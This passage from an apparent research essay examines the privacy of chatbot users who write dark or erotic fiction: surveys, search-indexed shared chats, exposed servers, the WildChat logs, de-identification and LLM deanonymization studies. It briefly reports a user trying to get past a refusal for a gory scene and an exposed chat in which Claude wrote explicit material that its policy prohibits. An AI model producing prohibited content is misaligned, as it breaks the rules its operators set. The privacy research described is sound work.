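Questionnaires probably make users look more careful than they are. Nearly a quarter of Malki and colleagues' participants said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms, but the researchers cite an earlier UK study in which fewer than 1% of people clicked through to one. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 37% of those who used chatbots in their free time said they entered nothing sensitive. The researchers note that someone who asks what to do about their depression may not consider the question sensitive. A novelist might likewise say she entered nothing sensitive because her story is invented, even if she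 would not want a colleague to read it.

### Writing with a reader in mind

The best evidence on whether users write differently when they believe someone is reading comes from people who share an account and can see one another's chats. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 such users in Korea, recruited through personal contacts and online communities, and interviewed 36. They found that people changed their behavior because they knew others might look. Some had a rule of deleting their own sensitive questions, and one account owner never entered personal concerns. They had reason to be careful, since 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted to opening other people's chats.

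It mattered who the reader was. One person who shared with strangers through a subscription service preferred it to sharing with friends: "With close friends, I became more self-conscious, almost shy." If that is common, Ruth may feel less inhibited by a contractor she will never meet than by her sister. This pattern would also fit the mild concern about staff access in the UK survey, though neither study tested the connection.

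The closest evidence on erotic writing comes from *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 people who had, or used to have, an AI romantic partner. They were recruited between April and July 2025, and the relationships studied could include sexual exchanges and role-play. Among other things, participants worried about their conversations being exposed and about surveillance by the platform. Some responded by concealing their identity and keeping the relationship separate from the rest of their online lives, which hides who is writing but doesn't necessarily change what they write. Participants tended to relax their limits on what they disclosed as they grew closer to the AI partner. The people most afraid of exposure may be missing from these results, because some of those approached for the study felt ashamed to discuss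 the subject.

Users express similar views in forum posts. One user quoted in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) objected to a company "scraping the roleplay chats" to update its AI. The researchers interpreted the post as a claim of ownership, with the user seeing the role-play as their own story rather than raw material for a product.

Violent fiction brings another fear, that a reader or a program will mistake the story for a plan. Some of the 18 American women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) had a similar worry about asking questions on sexual and reproductive health. They thought that certain keywords, or the state they lived in, could get a conversation flagged as criminal. Thirteen of the 18 were unaware of the privacy rules for chatbots or had no confidence in them. The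 worry about being flagged was mostly about abortion law, so it is only a rough guide to how crime writers feel.

General surveys do include some writers of violent scenes. One of Grosse and Ebert's respondents had tried to get past a chatbot's refusal while writing a book with a gory scene, and evidently kept going. A writer who drops a scene because she fears someone will read the chat leaves no transcript, and she would appear in a survey only if it included questions about what people had decided not to write. Even then, she might not remember, or might say she had lost interest. Self-reports can show that self-censorship happens, but they are a poor measure of how much dark fiction it prevents.

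### What a user can agree to

Ruth never changed her settings, but this doesn't show that she accepted the risks that come with them. A person can accept a risk only if she knows roughly what it is. Ruth would need to know that people at the company can sometimes read her chats, that a copy can remain after she deletes them, and that a court can demand that copy. Malki and colleagues report that 60% of users had not heard that people at the company can sometimes read chats. One of their participants complained that "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

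Many users might agree if a provider asked them plainly, since nearly half of the same sample were at most slightly concerned about staff reading chats. But a provider that guesses Ruth would have said yes still doesn't have her consent, and the guess is weaker for dark fiction than for a shopping list. The users in Tran and colleagues' scenarios cared whether anyone had asked them first. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026), about half of the participants wanted to know who could access their information and conversations, and one wanted independent proof that companies delete chats when they promise to.

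Better explanations would only partly help Ruth. A provider could tell her in one sentence that its staff may read her chapter, and she could decide whether she minded, but she would still have to guess how likely they were to read it.

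## Chats found in public: shared links, screenshots and breaches

Providers at least disclose in their privacy policies that their staff may read chats. Strangers have also been able to read chats that users thought were private, usually because the user had pressed a share button.

Suppose Ruth likes her chapter enough to show it to one friend. She clicks the share button, sends the link and forgets about it. Strictly speaking, she has broken her promise to show the text to nobody, but she would probably still call the chapter private.

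### From the share button to a search result

According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, a shared link on Claude opens a snapshot of the chat from the moment of sharing. The snapshot excludes attached files, as well as later messages unless the user updates it. The address is a random string too long to guess, but anyone who has it can read the page without an account.

A search engine has to learn the page's address before it can list the page. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* describes the two usual ways this happens. The site's owner can submit addresses, for instance in a sitemap, which is a list of the site's pages, or somebody can post the address on a page that the search engine already knows. Anthropic says it publishes no sitemap of shared chats, which suggests that search engines found them the second way. In Ruth's case, her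 friend passes the link to another friend, who posts it on a forum.

One case doesn't clearly fit this account. When an earlier batch of Claude chats appeared in search results in September 2025, Anthropic said that users had posted the links online. But one user whose chat appeared told Forbes (2025) that they had not posted the conversation, which was about work. The user may have forgotten, a recipient may have posted the link, or it may have become public some other way.

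Search engines collect pages with programs called crawlers. Site owners can restrict what search engines collect and list in two ways, which can interfere with each other. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not open. A "noindex" instruction on a single page is meant to keep that page out of search results. If robots.txt blocks the page, a crawler that obeys it never reads the noindex instruction, and the search engine can still list the address if it has found it elsewhere. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found this combination on Claude's shared pages on 27 July 2026. Such a search result may show little more than the address, but anyone who clicks on it gets the whole chat.

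WIRED checked a sample of the same pages and found no noindex tag. Search Engine Journal found the instruction in the header that the server sends with the page, but a site can also put it in the page's code, so the two outlets may have looked in different places. Anthropic may also have added it between the two checks. The company now says every shared page has the instruction, which works only if crawlers are allowed to open the page and read it.

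The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may also save a copy of a shared chat, which people can still read after the original changes or disappears. The copy contains the full text at a different address, where the provider's noindex instruction doesn't apply.

### Taking the page down again

Ruth now wants to make her chapter private again. She should switch off the shared link, whether or not she also deletes the chat from her history, because the shared page is a separate copy. When a chat has turned up in search results, Anthropic tells the user to switch off the link and doesn't suggest deleting the chat.

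Once she does, the page stops opening immediately. The search result can stay up until the search engine checks the address again. She can speed up its removal from Google with the company's tool for reporting outdated content, but she can't use the removal request meant for site owners, because the site belongs to Anthropic.

Removing only the search result protects the user less than taking down the page itself. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* explains that Google can't take a page off the web and that other search engines may still list it. In July 2026 the Claude chats disappeared from Google while Bing still showed "about 612 results". Nolan's (2026) *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* reported that many of the pages still opened for anyone with the address. A user who saw the news, searched Google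 and found nothing could easily have concluded that the problem was over.

Chats removed from Google's results can remain in the Wayback Machine, which needs a separate request to exclude them. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations there after OpenAI had begun clearing them from Google. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude them, but that OpenAI had not made one. Some months later, Hakan wrote in *Edition 5*, a newsletter about retrieving archived websites, that the chats no longer seemed to be accessible there.

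By then other people had copies. The Washington Post had downloaded 93,268 shared ChatGPT conversations from the archive for an analysis. For *SHARECHAT* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to collect 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, which they de-identified with software and plan to release to other researchers. If Ruth's chapter were in that collection, it could outlast her account, the link and the archive's copy.

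Yan and colleagues defend this by arguing that people who create a link clearly intend to make the chat public. That is hard to accept, because someone who sends a link to a friend intends the friend to read it, and The Washington Post acknowledges that many of the people in its sample may not have realised what would happen to their chats. The researchers' argument that they bypassed no login and took nothing from private accounts is more convincing.

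### ChatGPT, Grok and Claude

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a chat could tick a box to make it "discoverable" by search engines. By default, shared chats stayed out of search results. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google searches were turning up chats shared this way, including one in which the user described their sex life and said they had post-traumatic stress disorder.

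OpenAI at first defended the box as "sufficiently clear", but a day after the report it announced it was withdrawing the option. In a statement reprinted by Search Engine Land, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to "accidentally share things they didn't intend to". PC Gamer suggests that a user in a hurry might take the box for a terms-of-service prompt, or think a friend couldn't open the link unless the chat was discoverable. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison took the episode as a lesson in how hard privacy settings are to design (*The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, 2025).

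Grok's share feature had no checkbox for users to misread. Pressing the share button published the conversation on Grok's website, where search engines could find it, and Forbes (2025) found no warning or disclaimer. A user who only wanted to email a chat to one person therefore made it public. Digital Digging had noticed Grok chats in Google while reporting on ChatGPT, and thought they were disappearing quickly, but on 20 August 2025 Forbes could still find very large numbers of them.

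Anthropic had tried to keep Claude's shared chats out of search engines. Since at least September 2025, when the first batch appeared, it had used its robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away from them. In late July 2026 a Reddit user pointed out that a simple search of Claude's share addresses returned a long list of conversations. Google stopped showing them within about a day. Anthropic said the links "are not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves".

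Claude can also produce artifacts, which are documents, web pages and small apps that a user can share separately from the chat. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that the artifacts still appeared in Google on the Monday afternoon, when the chats no longer did. If Ruth had asked Claude to lay out her chapter as a document and had shared both the chat and the document, she would have two pages to take down.

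The companies disagree about who was responsible. Google told Ars Technica, for *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, that OpenAI was responsible for the indexing in 2025. A year later, Google said that neither it nor any other search engine decides which pages are public. Anthropic said its users were responsible. These statements may all be accurate, but only Anthropic can add a noindex instruction to Claude's pages or change the site's robots.txt file, and it had known since the previous September that robots.txt alone was not enough.

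### How many chats

Published counts for ChatGPT differ by a factor of more than twenty. Two of the larger counts in the table come from the 404 Media articles *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* and *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*, which report on collections that researchers found.

| Chatbot | Count | What the number covers | Source |
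|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nearly 4,500 | Chats in Google's index, July 2025 | PC Gamer |
| ChatGPT | Nearly 50,000 | Chats that OpenAI had cleared from Google, August 2025 | Digital Digging |
| ChatGPT | Nearly 100,000 | Chats from Google's index that one researcher copied | 404 Media |
| ChatGPT | 110,000 | Copies in the Wayback Machine, August 2025 | Digital Digging |
| Grok | More than 370,000 | Google's estimate of the chats in its index, August 2025 | Forbes |
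| Claude | About 612 | Results on Bing, July 2026 | WIRED |
| Several chatbots | More than 130,000 | Copies on the Internet Archive | 404 Media |

The estimates differ largely because people counted different things. The archive's copies include pages that may never have appeared in Google, since the archive needed only the address. The best-supported figure for ChatGPT chats in Google is nearly 100,000. Slashdot's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had the conversations and that OpenAI did not dispute the number. The first reports of 4,500 were much too low.

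The figure of 370,000 Grok chats is less reliable than its wide circulation suggests. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, gives the same number, but it comes from the estimate Google displays above its search results, and nobody had checked it by opening the pages. Yan and colleagues collected only 14,415 Grok chats from the Wayback Machine, though an archive captures only some of what is online. Grok plausibly exposed more chats than ChatGPT, since it published every shared chat and ChatGPT published only those whose users ticked a box, but the counts are too different in kind to prove it.

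In July 2026, press counts of the shared Claude chats appearing in search results differed by orders of magnitude. The Indian Express' *Your Claude AI chats may be searchable on Google* reported dozens of conversations, TechSpot hundreds, and The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* thousands. The number of results was shrinking while reporters looked, and different search engines showed different chats.

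Ruth can't work out her odds of exposure from these numbers. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, so 100,000 chats are a tiny part of what people typed into it. But dividing one number by the other would mix chats with people, and it would average people who share chats with people who don't. Shared links pose no risk to someone who never presses the share button, while the risk to someone who does depends on how many links people create and how many of those leak. Outsiders see only the leaked links and have no count of the sessions that stayed private, so they can tell that exposure happens but not how often.

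### Fiction, role-play and erotica among the finds

Some of the exposed chats were similar to what Ruth asked for. WIRED lists erotic role-play among the Claude conversations, and Nolan found erotica among them, along with programming help, work notes and fake book reviews. In one chat, labelled as shared by Anthropic, Claude wrote explicit material that the company's policy prohibits.

It is harder to say how much of the exposed material was fiction. The Washington Post analysed the 47,000 conversations in its download that were mainly in English. It found that people "are overwhelmingly turning to the chatbot for advice and companionship", as quoted by Slashdot, and not to get work done. Yan and colleagues used a language model to sort each user message into one of 24 categories, including one for writing fiction and one for playing games or roles, then merged the categories into seven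 groups. Seeking information made up 39.6% of requests, writing 10.1% and self-expression 8.1%. Each group combines several kinds of request, so these figures don't show what share were stories.

The same researchers ran two automated filters over the conversations to find toxic content, which includes threats, insults and obscenity. OpenAI's filter flagged content in 9.4% of the conversations. Some of that could be dark fiction, but it could equally be users swearing at the chatbot in frustration.

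Yan and colleagues suggest that people may share their milder chats and keep the rest to themselves. This would explain why OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of user messages in their collection of shared chats, against 6.05% in WildChat, a set of logs that users had agreed to release in return for free access. The idea is plausible, and if it is right, dark fiction is less common among shared chats than among chats in general. But the evidence is thin, because the filter flagged almost as few messages (3.08%) in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of logs.

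A stranger who finds a shared ChatGPT conversation sees no username, but the text can still identify the user. Digital Digging describes a user in an Arabic-speaking country who asked ChatGPT for a story about how the president had, roughly, "screwed over the Egyptian people". ChatGPT wrote a detailed critique that covered mass arrests and the use of the military to stay in power. Details in the conversation could lead back to the user, according to Digital Digging, and exposure could have consequences much more serious than embarrassment.

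Another example from Digital Digging shows how readers can misjudge a chat they find. A user wrote in Italian, "I am the lawyer for a multinational group," explained that the group wanted to move an Amazonian community off its land to build a dam, and asked how to get the lowest price from people who didn't know what the land was worth. Digital Digging presents this as a real lawyer revealing a real strategy, and it may be. But people also start role-play by saying who they are, and nothing in the quoted lines rules out a law student doing an exercise or a novelist trying out a villain.

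The same problem is worse for Ruth's chapter, because its narrator says "I" while tormenting a man in a cellar. Her shared page would at least include the prompt, so a careful reader could see that she had asked for a chapter and had said it was just for her.

### Screenshots, publication, feeds and extensions

Users who want to avoid links can send a screenshot or paste the text into a message, as The Indian Express suggests. This keeps the chapter away from crawlers, because a picture on a friend's phone has no web address. But Ruth loses the one advantage of a link, which is that she can switch it off. Once she sends a screenshot, she depends on her friend's discretion for as long as the friend keeps it. If the friend posts only the worst paragraph, people who see it won't know it comes from a story.

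A year later, Ruth might reread the chapter, decide it is the best thing she has written, fix the ending and publish it on a fiction site under a pen name. When she typed that it was just for her, she was telling the truth about what she wanted that evening, but people often change their minds about their own writing. Neither Ruth nor the provider can know at the time of writing which private chapters will stay private.

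In June 2025, people using Meta's AI chatbot shared text conversations, audio clips and images on a public feed, seemingly by accident, according to Axios. Android Authority's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026) adds that these users had ignored or misunderstood a disclaimer. The ChatGPT box had led to the same kind of mistake, but strangers were more likely to see the Meta posts. A feed shows posts to people who haven't searched for them, while a page in Google's index may go months without a visitor.

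Browser extensions, small programs that add features such as ad blocking or grammar checking, can also copy chats. An extension with permission to read the pages a person visits can read a chat on one of them and send a copy elsewhere. The ShareGPT extension copied chats at users' request, and Yan and colleagues list a research collection of 94,145 conversations under its name. An extension with a hidden purpose could use the same permission to copy chats without asking.

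Temporary chats and sealed hardware would not protect Ruth from such an extension. Opening the chat in a browser profile with no extensions would protect her better.

### Servers that anyone could read

Ruth could avoid share buttons, screenshots and suspicious extensions and still have her chapter exposed because somebody else set up a server badly. The best evidence on role-play chats exposed this way comes from the security firm UpGuard, which searched for computers running llama.cpp, the program that left so little behind on Murtuza's disks. People can also use llama.cpp to run a service for others over the internet, and if they configure it carelessly, anyone who connects can see the prompts.

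In March 2025 UpGuard found around 400 exposed AI systems, with 117 internet addresses leaking prompts, according to WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025). Two of the addresses were generating sexually explicit role-play (UpGuard, 2025). The researchers collected prompts for 24 hours, and the text reached the open web almost as fast as people typed it, although the users had not shared a link. Some of the scenarios depicted the sexual abuse of children, according to Kost's *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (2025).

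UpGuard calls the overall risk from llama.cpp low because so few of these servers are on the internet. The finding is also no reason to avoid running a model at home, as long as the program accepts connections only from the user's own computer. If Ruth opened it up so that she could write from her phone on the train, she would have to secure it herself, which the operators of those servers failed to do.

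Larger services make similar mistakes. Vyro AI, whose products include the chat apps Chatly and Chatbotx, left open a database containing 116 gigabytes of live logs, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*. The logs included users' prompts and bearer tokens, which an app sends to prove that a user has logged in. Somebody who copied a valid token might have been able to get into the user's account. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the database since mid-February 2025, and researchers discovered the leak on 22 April. This doesn't prove that a stranger took anything from it.

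The database held only two to seven days of logs at a time. Such a short retention period limits what a court order or a single break-in can expose. It offers much less protection when a database stays open, because someone who returned every two days from February to April could have collected all the logs from that period.

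## Chat logs released for research and what they show about dark fiction

WildChat is a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Its users agreed twice to let strangers read their chats, unlike most people whose chats leaked through search engines or open servers. The collection is the best public evidence of what people ask for when they want fiction from a chatbot, and it also shows how well de-identification hides who they are.

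### Free access in return for publication

Suppose Ruth doesn't want the cellar chapter on her own ChatGPT account and finds a free website that offers the same models without registration. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two such chatbots, which the researchers ran from April 2023 on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. One used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4. The researchers paid for the service and kept the conversations.

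Users first saw a notice that their data might be used for research and product development, published, and kept for as long as necessary. A pop-up then read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Users had to accept both to reach the chatbot. These notices were far plainer than a privacy policy, though some people will have clicked through without reading them.

The first full release, with chats up to May 2024, contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 network addresses. Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. The researchers also replaced each network address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address. They left in the user's country and state, the time of each message and some information about the browser. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could let other researchers link conversations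 by the same person. They also write that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual, but later studies make that claim less believable.

The people who used these chatbots were not typical chatbot users. Hugging Face attracts people who work with computers, and links to the chatbots circulated on Reddit. The lack of a login may also have attracted people who wanted to type things they would avoid on a site that identified them. Some may have used the chatbots to keep risky requests off their own OpenAI accounts.

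In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a later and larger WildChat release with the 2024 chats of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used either service on ten days or fewer, creative writing and editing made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot is also a poor baseline for fiction, because it belongs to a search engine and about half of its users' requests were simple factual questions. An ordinary ChatGPT account probably falls between the two, but neither dataset shows where.

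### How much of WildChat is fiction

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined the 573,453 English-language conversations in the first full release. They excluded chats containing words such as "python" or "cover letter", then used a language model to classify the rest from their first three exchanges. The model classified each chat by whether the user wanted fiction, whether it was fanfiction (stories using characters or settings from existing works), and whether it was sexually explicit. Fiction included role-play, scripts and "what if" questions about invented characters.

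All three researchers checked the model by reading the same 300 random conversations and agreeing on the right labels. When the model labeled a conversation as fiction, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 94% of the fiction in the sample. It did worse on explicit content, where 84% of its labels were right and it found 69% of the cases.

The model found fiction in 195,271 conversations, or 34%. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%, because 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The most prolific of them started nearly the same scene, from the world of the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months.

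The 7.1% is the better starting point for estimating how many people ask chatbots for stories. Heavy users' stories take up so much of the logs, though, that the 34% is a better starting point for estimating what a reviewer would read or a model would be trained on. Ruth, with her one chapter, is closer to the many people who asked once or twice.

Other counts of the same logs give different figures. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used the larger release, counted individual prompts, and defined a story more narrowly.

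| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | WildChat conversations in English that involve fiction | 34% |
| Gupta and colleagues | The same, with one conversation per user | 7.1% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | WildChat prompts in English, at least 20 words long, that ask for a story | 10.8% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Creative writing and editing among WildChat's light users | 21.6% |
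| Hicke and Tomlinson | Creative writing and editing among Copilot's light users | 3.5% |

The 7.1% and 21.6% figures are hard to reconcile, since both calculations limit the influence of heavy users. The second figure covers a broader category and a larger release, which may explain some of the gap. The studies are more consistent on the pattern. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found that writing stories and scripts was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but not in a sample limited to one conversation per IP address.

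### How much of the fiction is dark

None of these studies measured dark fiction as such. They measured sexual content and "toxicity", which only partly overlap with it.

Gupta and colleagues found that 27% of the fiction conversations were sexually explicit. Nine in ten of the explicit conversations in their data were fiction. The true numbers are probably higher, because the model missed many cases. It labelled 57,724 conversations explicit, including some that weren't fiction. If 84% of those labels were right, and the model found only 69% of all explicit conversations, the real total would be about 70,000. This estimate is rough because a sample of 300 conversations contains only a few dozen explicit ones.

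Deshmukh and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of story prompts were explicit. Their definition also included fetish content and body humour, and their model detected 97% of the explicit prompts in a test sample, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that users had changed.

The other label, "toxic", applied to 35% of the fiction conversations, but it matches what Ruth asked for less closely than it seems to. The researchers took the label from WildChat, which applies it to a conversation if either of two automated filters flags a single message, so one obscene insult in a long role-play is enough. Most of the flags are also for sexual content. According to Zhao and colleagues, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual, and across the dataset the filter marked material as sexual more than seven times as often as violent.

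The 35% is therefore weak evidence of how many people ask for violent stories. Violence may be much rarer than sex in these chats, or the filter may miss more of it when it is part of a story. A chapter like Ruth's, with a captive and a tormentor but no sex, might get neither label.

The wording of a prompt doesn't reliably predict how dark the reply will be, either. One user asked for a scene that revealed a video-game character as "violent, sadistic" and power-hungry. In the lines that Gupta and colleagues quote from the reply, the character walks into a food court with his girlfriend and smirks at his friends.

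Users were more persistent with explicit stories. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped successive versions of the same prompt and compared groups from the same user. Groups with explicit content were 1.78 times as large as those without. Refusals explain only part of this difference. The chatbots refused about 23% of explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others, but explicit groups were still 1.54 times as large where the chatbot had refused nothing. People who write explicit stories therefore tend to leave more text in the logs, which also keep the requests that the chatbot refused.

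### The solipsistic reader-writer

Gupta and colleagues use these logs to describe what they call the "solipsistic reader-writer", a person who directs a story and reads it in a closed loop with a machine. Fiction has usually passed from one person to another, but here nobody else wrote the story and perhaps nobody else will read it, which makes it more like a personal fantasy. The researchers compare it with pornography, as much for its repetition and immediate gratification as for its content.

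That person looks a lot like the user in the self-regarding argument. But the researchers present the idea as a possibility and say they don't know who the users are, why they wanted the stories, or whether they showed them to anyone. Some may have sat around a computer with friends, prepared a tabletop game or posted the results on a fanfiction site. A log contains only what the user typed and what the model replied, so it doesn't show whether someone later copied the text into an email. The researchers also didn't label statements of private use, so their figures don't show how many people wrote, as Ruth did, that a story was just for them.

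WildChat's conversations were also open on the provider's side, and anyone can download the stories. Gupta and colleagues quote at length from one user's many versions of a story about a time-travelling news editor called Meredith Lexington, and they built a website for browsing the fiction they had found. The user had agreed to publication and may be delighted. Still, "solipsistic" describes only how such a story is written, with no second person present, and the story can have any number of readers.

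### What removing names leaves behind

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested how much personal information was left in WildChat after its creators had removed names and contact details. They ran a commercial detection program on about 5,000 English conversations, each from a different address. The program found personal details in more than 70% of them, and one chat contained a real passport number. Almost 15% touched on sensitive matters that such programs aren't designed to detect, including sexual preferences and drug use.

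These figures describe an early version of WildChat, whose creators removed more data after the researchers reported their findings. The 70% figure also overstates the danger because the program counts any name, including invented ones.

Fiction is particularly hard for de-identification software to handle. Suppose Ruth calls the man in the cellar Daniel. The software can detect that "Daniel" is a name, but not whether he is invented or her former boss. Deleting every name would help protect the real Daniel, but it would make thousands of harmless stories hard to follow, and a colleague could still recognise him from his limp, his office and the argument about the parking space. So de-identification can also fail to protect someone who never used the chatbot or agreed to anything.

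Sometimes the story itself is sensitive, and removing names leaves it intact. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that an erotic story can embarrass its author, or cause worse harm, if it reaches the wrong people.

### A repeated story as a signature

Gupta and colleagues could not count users accurately by network address alone, because somebody who wrote at home, in a café and at the library would appear as three users. They therefore treated addresses in the same state as one person when those addresses had sent very similar prompts. This reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

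They did it to improve their statistics and did not try to name anyone. The method worked because people repeat themselves. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats. For the most active 2%, the figure was 69%. A story that someone keeps returning to can show that separate conversations came from the same person, even though every name in it is invented.

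Deshmukh and colleagues relied on the same habit. They linked near-identical story prompts across conversations, merged the addresses these came from, and called the results "inferred users". Starting a new chat did not stop them from linking drafts. When they could match a prompt to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time.

Nobody knows how often such links join two strangers by mistake. The researchers' two readers checked 100 pairs of prompts by hand and agreed with the computer on every pair. But they were judging whether two prompts were versions of the same text, and different people can send the same text. Zhao and colleagues found one ready-made prompt for explicit stories, copied from the internet, in chats from 211 different addresses. Gupta and colleagues warn that prompts built on a template can make their method merge too many users.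 Neither study could measure how often this happens, because neither had a list of real users to check against.

If Ruth tried her chapter on WildChat four times, from home and from her sister's flat, and opened each time with the same man in the same cellar, a researcher could reasonably guess that one person wrote all four. The guess would not reveal her name. But if she had also asked for help with a cover letter from one of those addresses, any identifying detail that de-identification software missed in the letter would also link her to the chapter. These programs usually check one text at a time, so they can miss risks that come from combining several texts.

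The two teams handled the risk differently. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that linking chats went beyond what WildChat provides. They paraphrase their examples and release only reference numbers and labels, so a chat that a user withdraws from WildChat drops out of their data too. Gupta and colleagues quote prompts word for word and argue that the users' explicit consent and the public interest together justify the work. Both positions are defensible, but a user who changes her mind cannot withdraw a quotation from a published paper.

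### Recognising a writer

*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested whether a program can recognise a person who is not repeating a story. The researchers took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat addresses, trained a system on most of them, and had it guess which address the rest came from. Its first guess was right 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Word choice identified people better than subject matter did. Accuracy fell to 42.9% after a program had paraphrased the prompts.

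The test assumed that the writer was one of the 1,034 users, which a real investigator usually couldn't know. The system did badly when it also had to decide whether a prompt came from anyone in the group. At the setting where both error rates were equal, the best version accepted 38% of outsiders and rejected 38% of members, compared with 50% for random guessing. Repeated requests, rather than personal style, may also account for some of the 64.2%, because the researchers picked the most active users and describe no step for removing near-duplicate prompts.

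Naming the person who wrote a text is a separate task, and for that the content matters more than the style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost a few dollars at most. However, all these users had linked their forum accounts to their professional profiles, so they had never tried to hide, and the researchers expect most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify.

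In December 2025, Anthropic released partly redacted interviews with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. These interviews offer a more realistic test.

- Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases singled out the speaker.
- Lermen and colleagues judged that their agent had correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong.
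- *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the attempt to all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in creative work, and reports 43 matches that passed several rounds of checking, or 3.4%.

No one outside Anthropic has a list of the true names, so any of these counts could be off. The spread from 67% to 3.4% still makes sense, because a scientist who describes a project has usually published a paper about it that a search can find. Nothing on the web matches Ruth's cellar scene unless she later posts the chapter on a fiction site, and then the log could lead to her pen name. None of these tests used violent or erotic stories. The risk is probably small for a single invented chapter, and it grows with a long history that mixes fiction with details about work and family.

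The same weaknesses matter for any chats protected mainly by de-identification, such as the copies Anthropic may keep for up to five years or the twenty million chats a court ordered OpenAI to hand over.

### Chats whose users never agreed to publication

The Copilot users in Hicke and Tomlinson's study had not clicked on a pop-up about publication, and Microsoft did not publish their chats, but the study used nearly 4.9 million of their messages. Software first removed details such as email addresses, then a language model sorted the conversations by purpose and subject. The study reports results for groups of more than 200 users. If Ruth had been in the sample, her chapter would have been counted as one more instance of creative writing.

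This protects individuals far better than releasing the text does, but outsiders learn only what the company's researchers chose to count. The study has a category for creative writing but none for violent or sexual fiction. Gupta and colleagues note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, and doubt that the omission reflects what people type.

WildChat can fill some of that gap. It shows that people ask chatbots for explicit and violent stories, sometimes for months, and it records their requests verbatim. Researchers can't use it to estimate how common such requests are on ordinary accounts, because it has two opposing biases. Users who knew that their chats might be published had a reason to withhold their most personal material, but not having to log in encouraged openness. The comparison with Copilot suggests that WildChat overstates the share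 of creative writing, but there is no similar comparison for dark fiction. The first release also ends in May 2024, and the models in it refused requests and lost track of long plots in ways that current models may not.

WildChat understates an ordinary user's exposure in one respect. Researchers had to guess which of its stories came from the same person. If Ruth writes on her own ChatGPT account, OpenAI can tell which stories are hers because every draft is stored under her login.

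## Experiments on whether models repeat or absorb their users' stories

OpenAI can train on the drafts stored under Ruth's login because she has never opted out. A model trained on her chapter might repeat part of it to a stranger. Even if it never did, training on thousands of stories like hers might slightly change how it responds to all its users.

### From transcript to training data

A model learns only from the transcripts its provider selects for training. The provider might take a random sample or prefer chats that users rated, and neither method would obviously exclude dark fiction. Software may then remove names and contact details, which leaves the plot intact.

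Ruth's chapter is most likely to drop out at the next step, filtering. A filter meant to keep violent or sexual text out of training could easily catch a torture scene, though a company that wants its chatbot to write good crime novels has a reason to keep some violent text. Many developers also remove exact repeats of 50 or more tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024). That would catch a story pasted in twice, but it could miss one that the chatbot had reworded.

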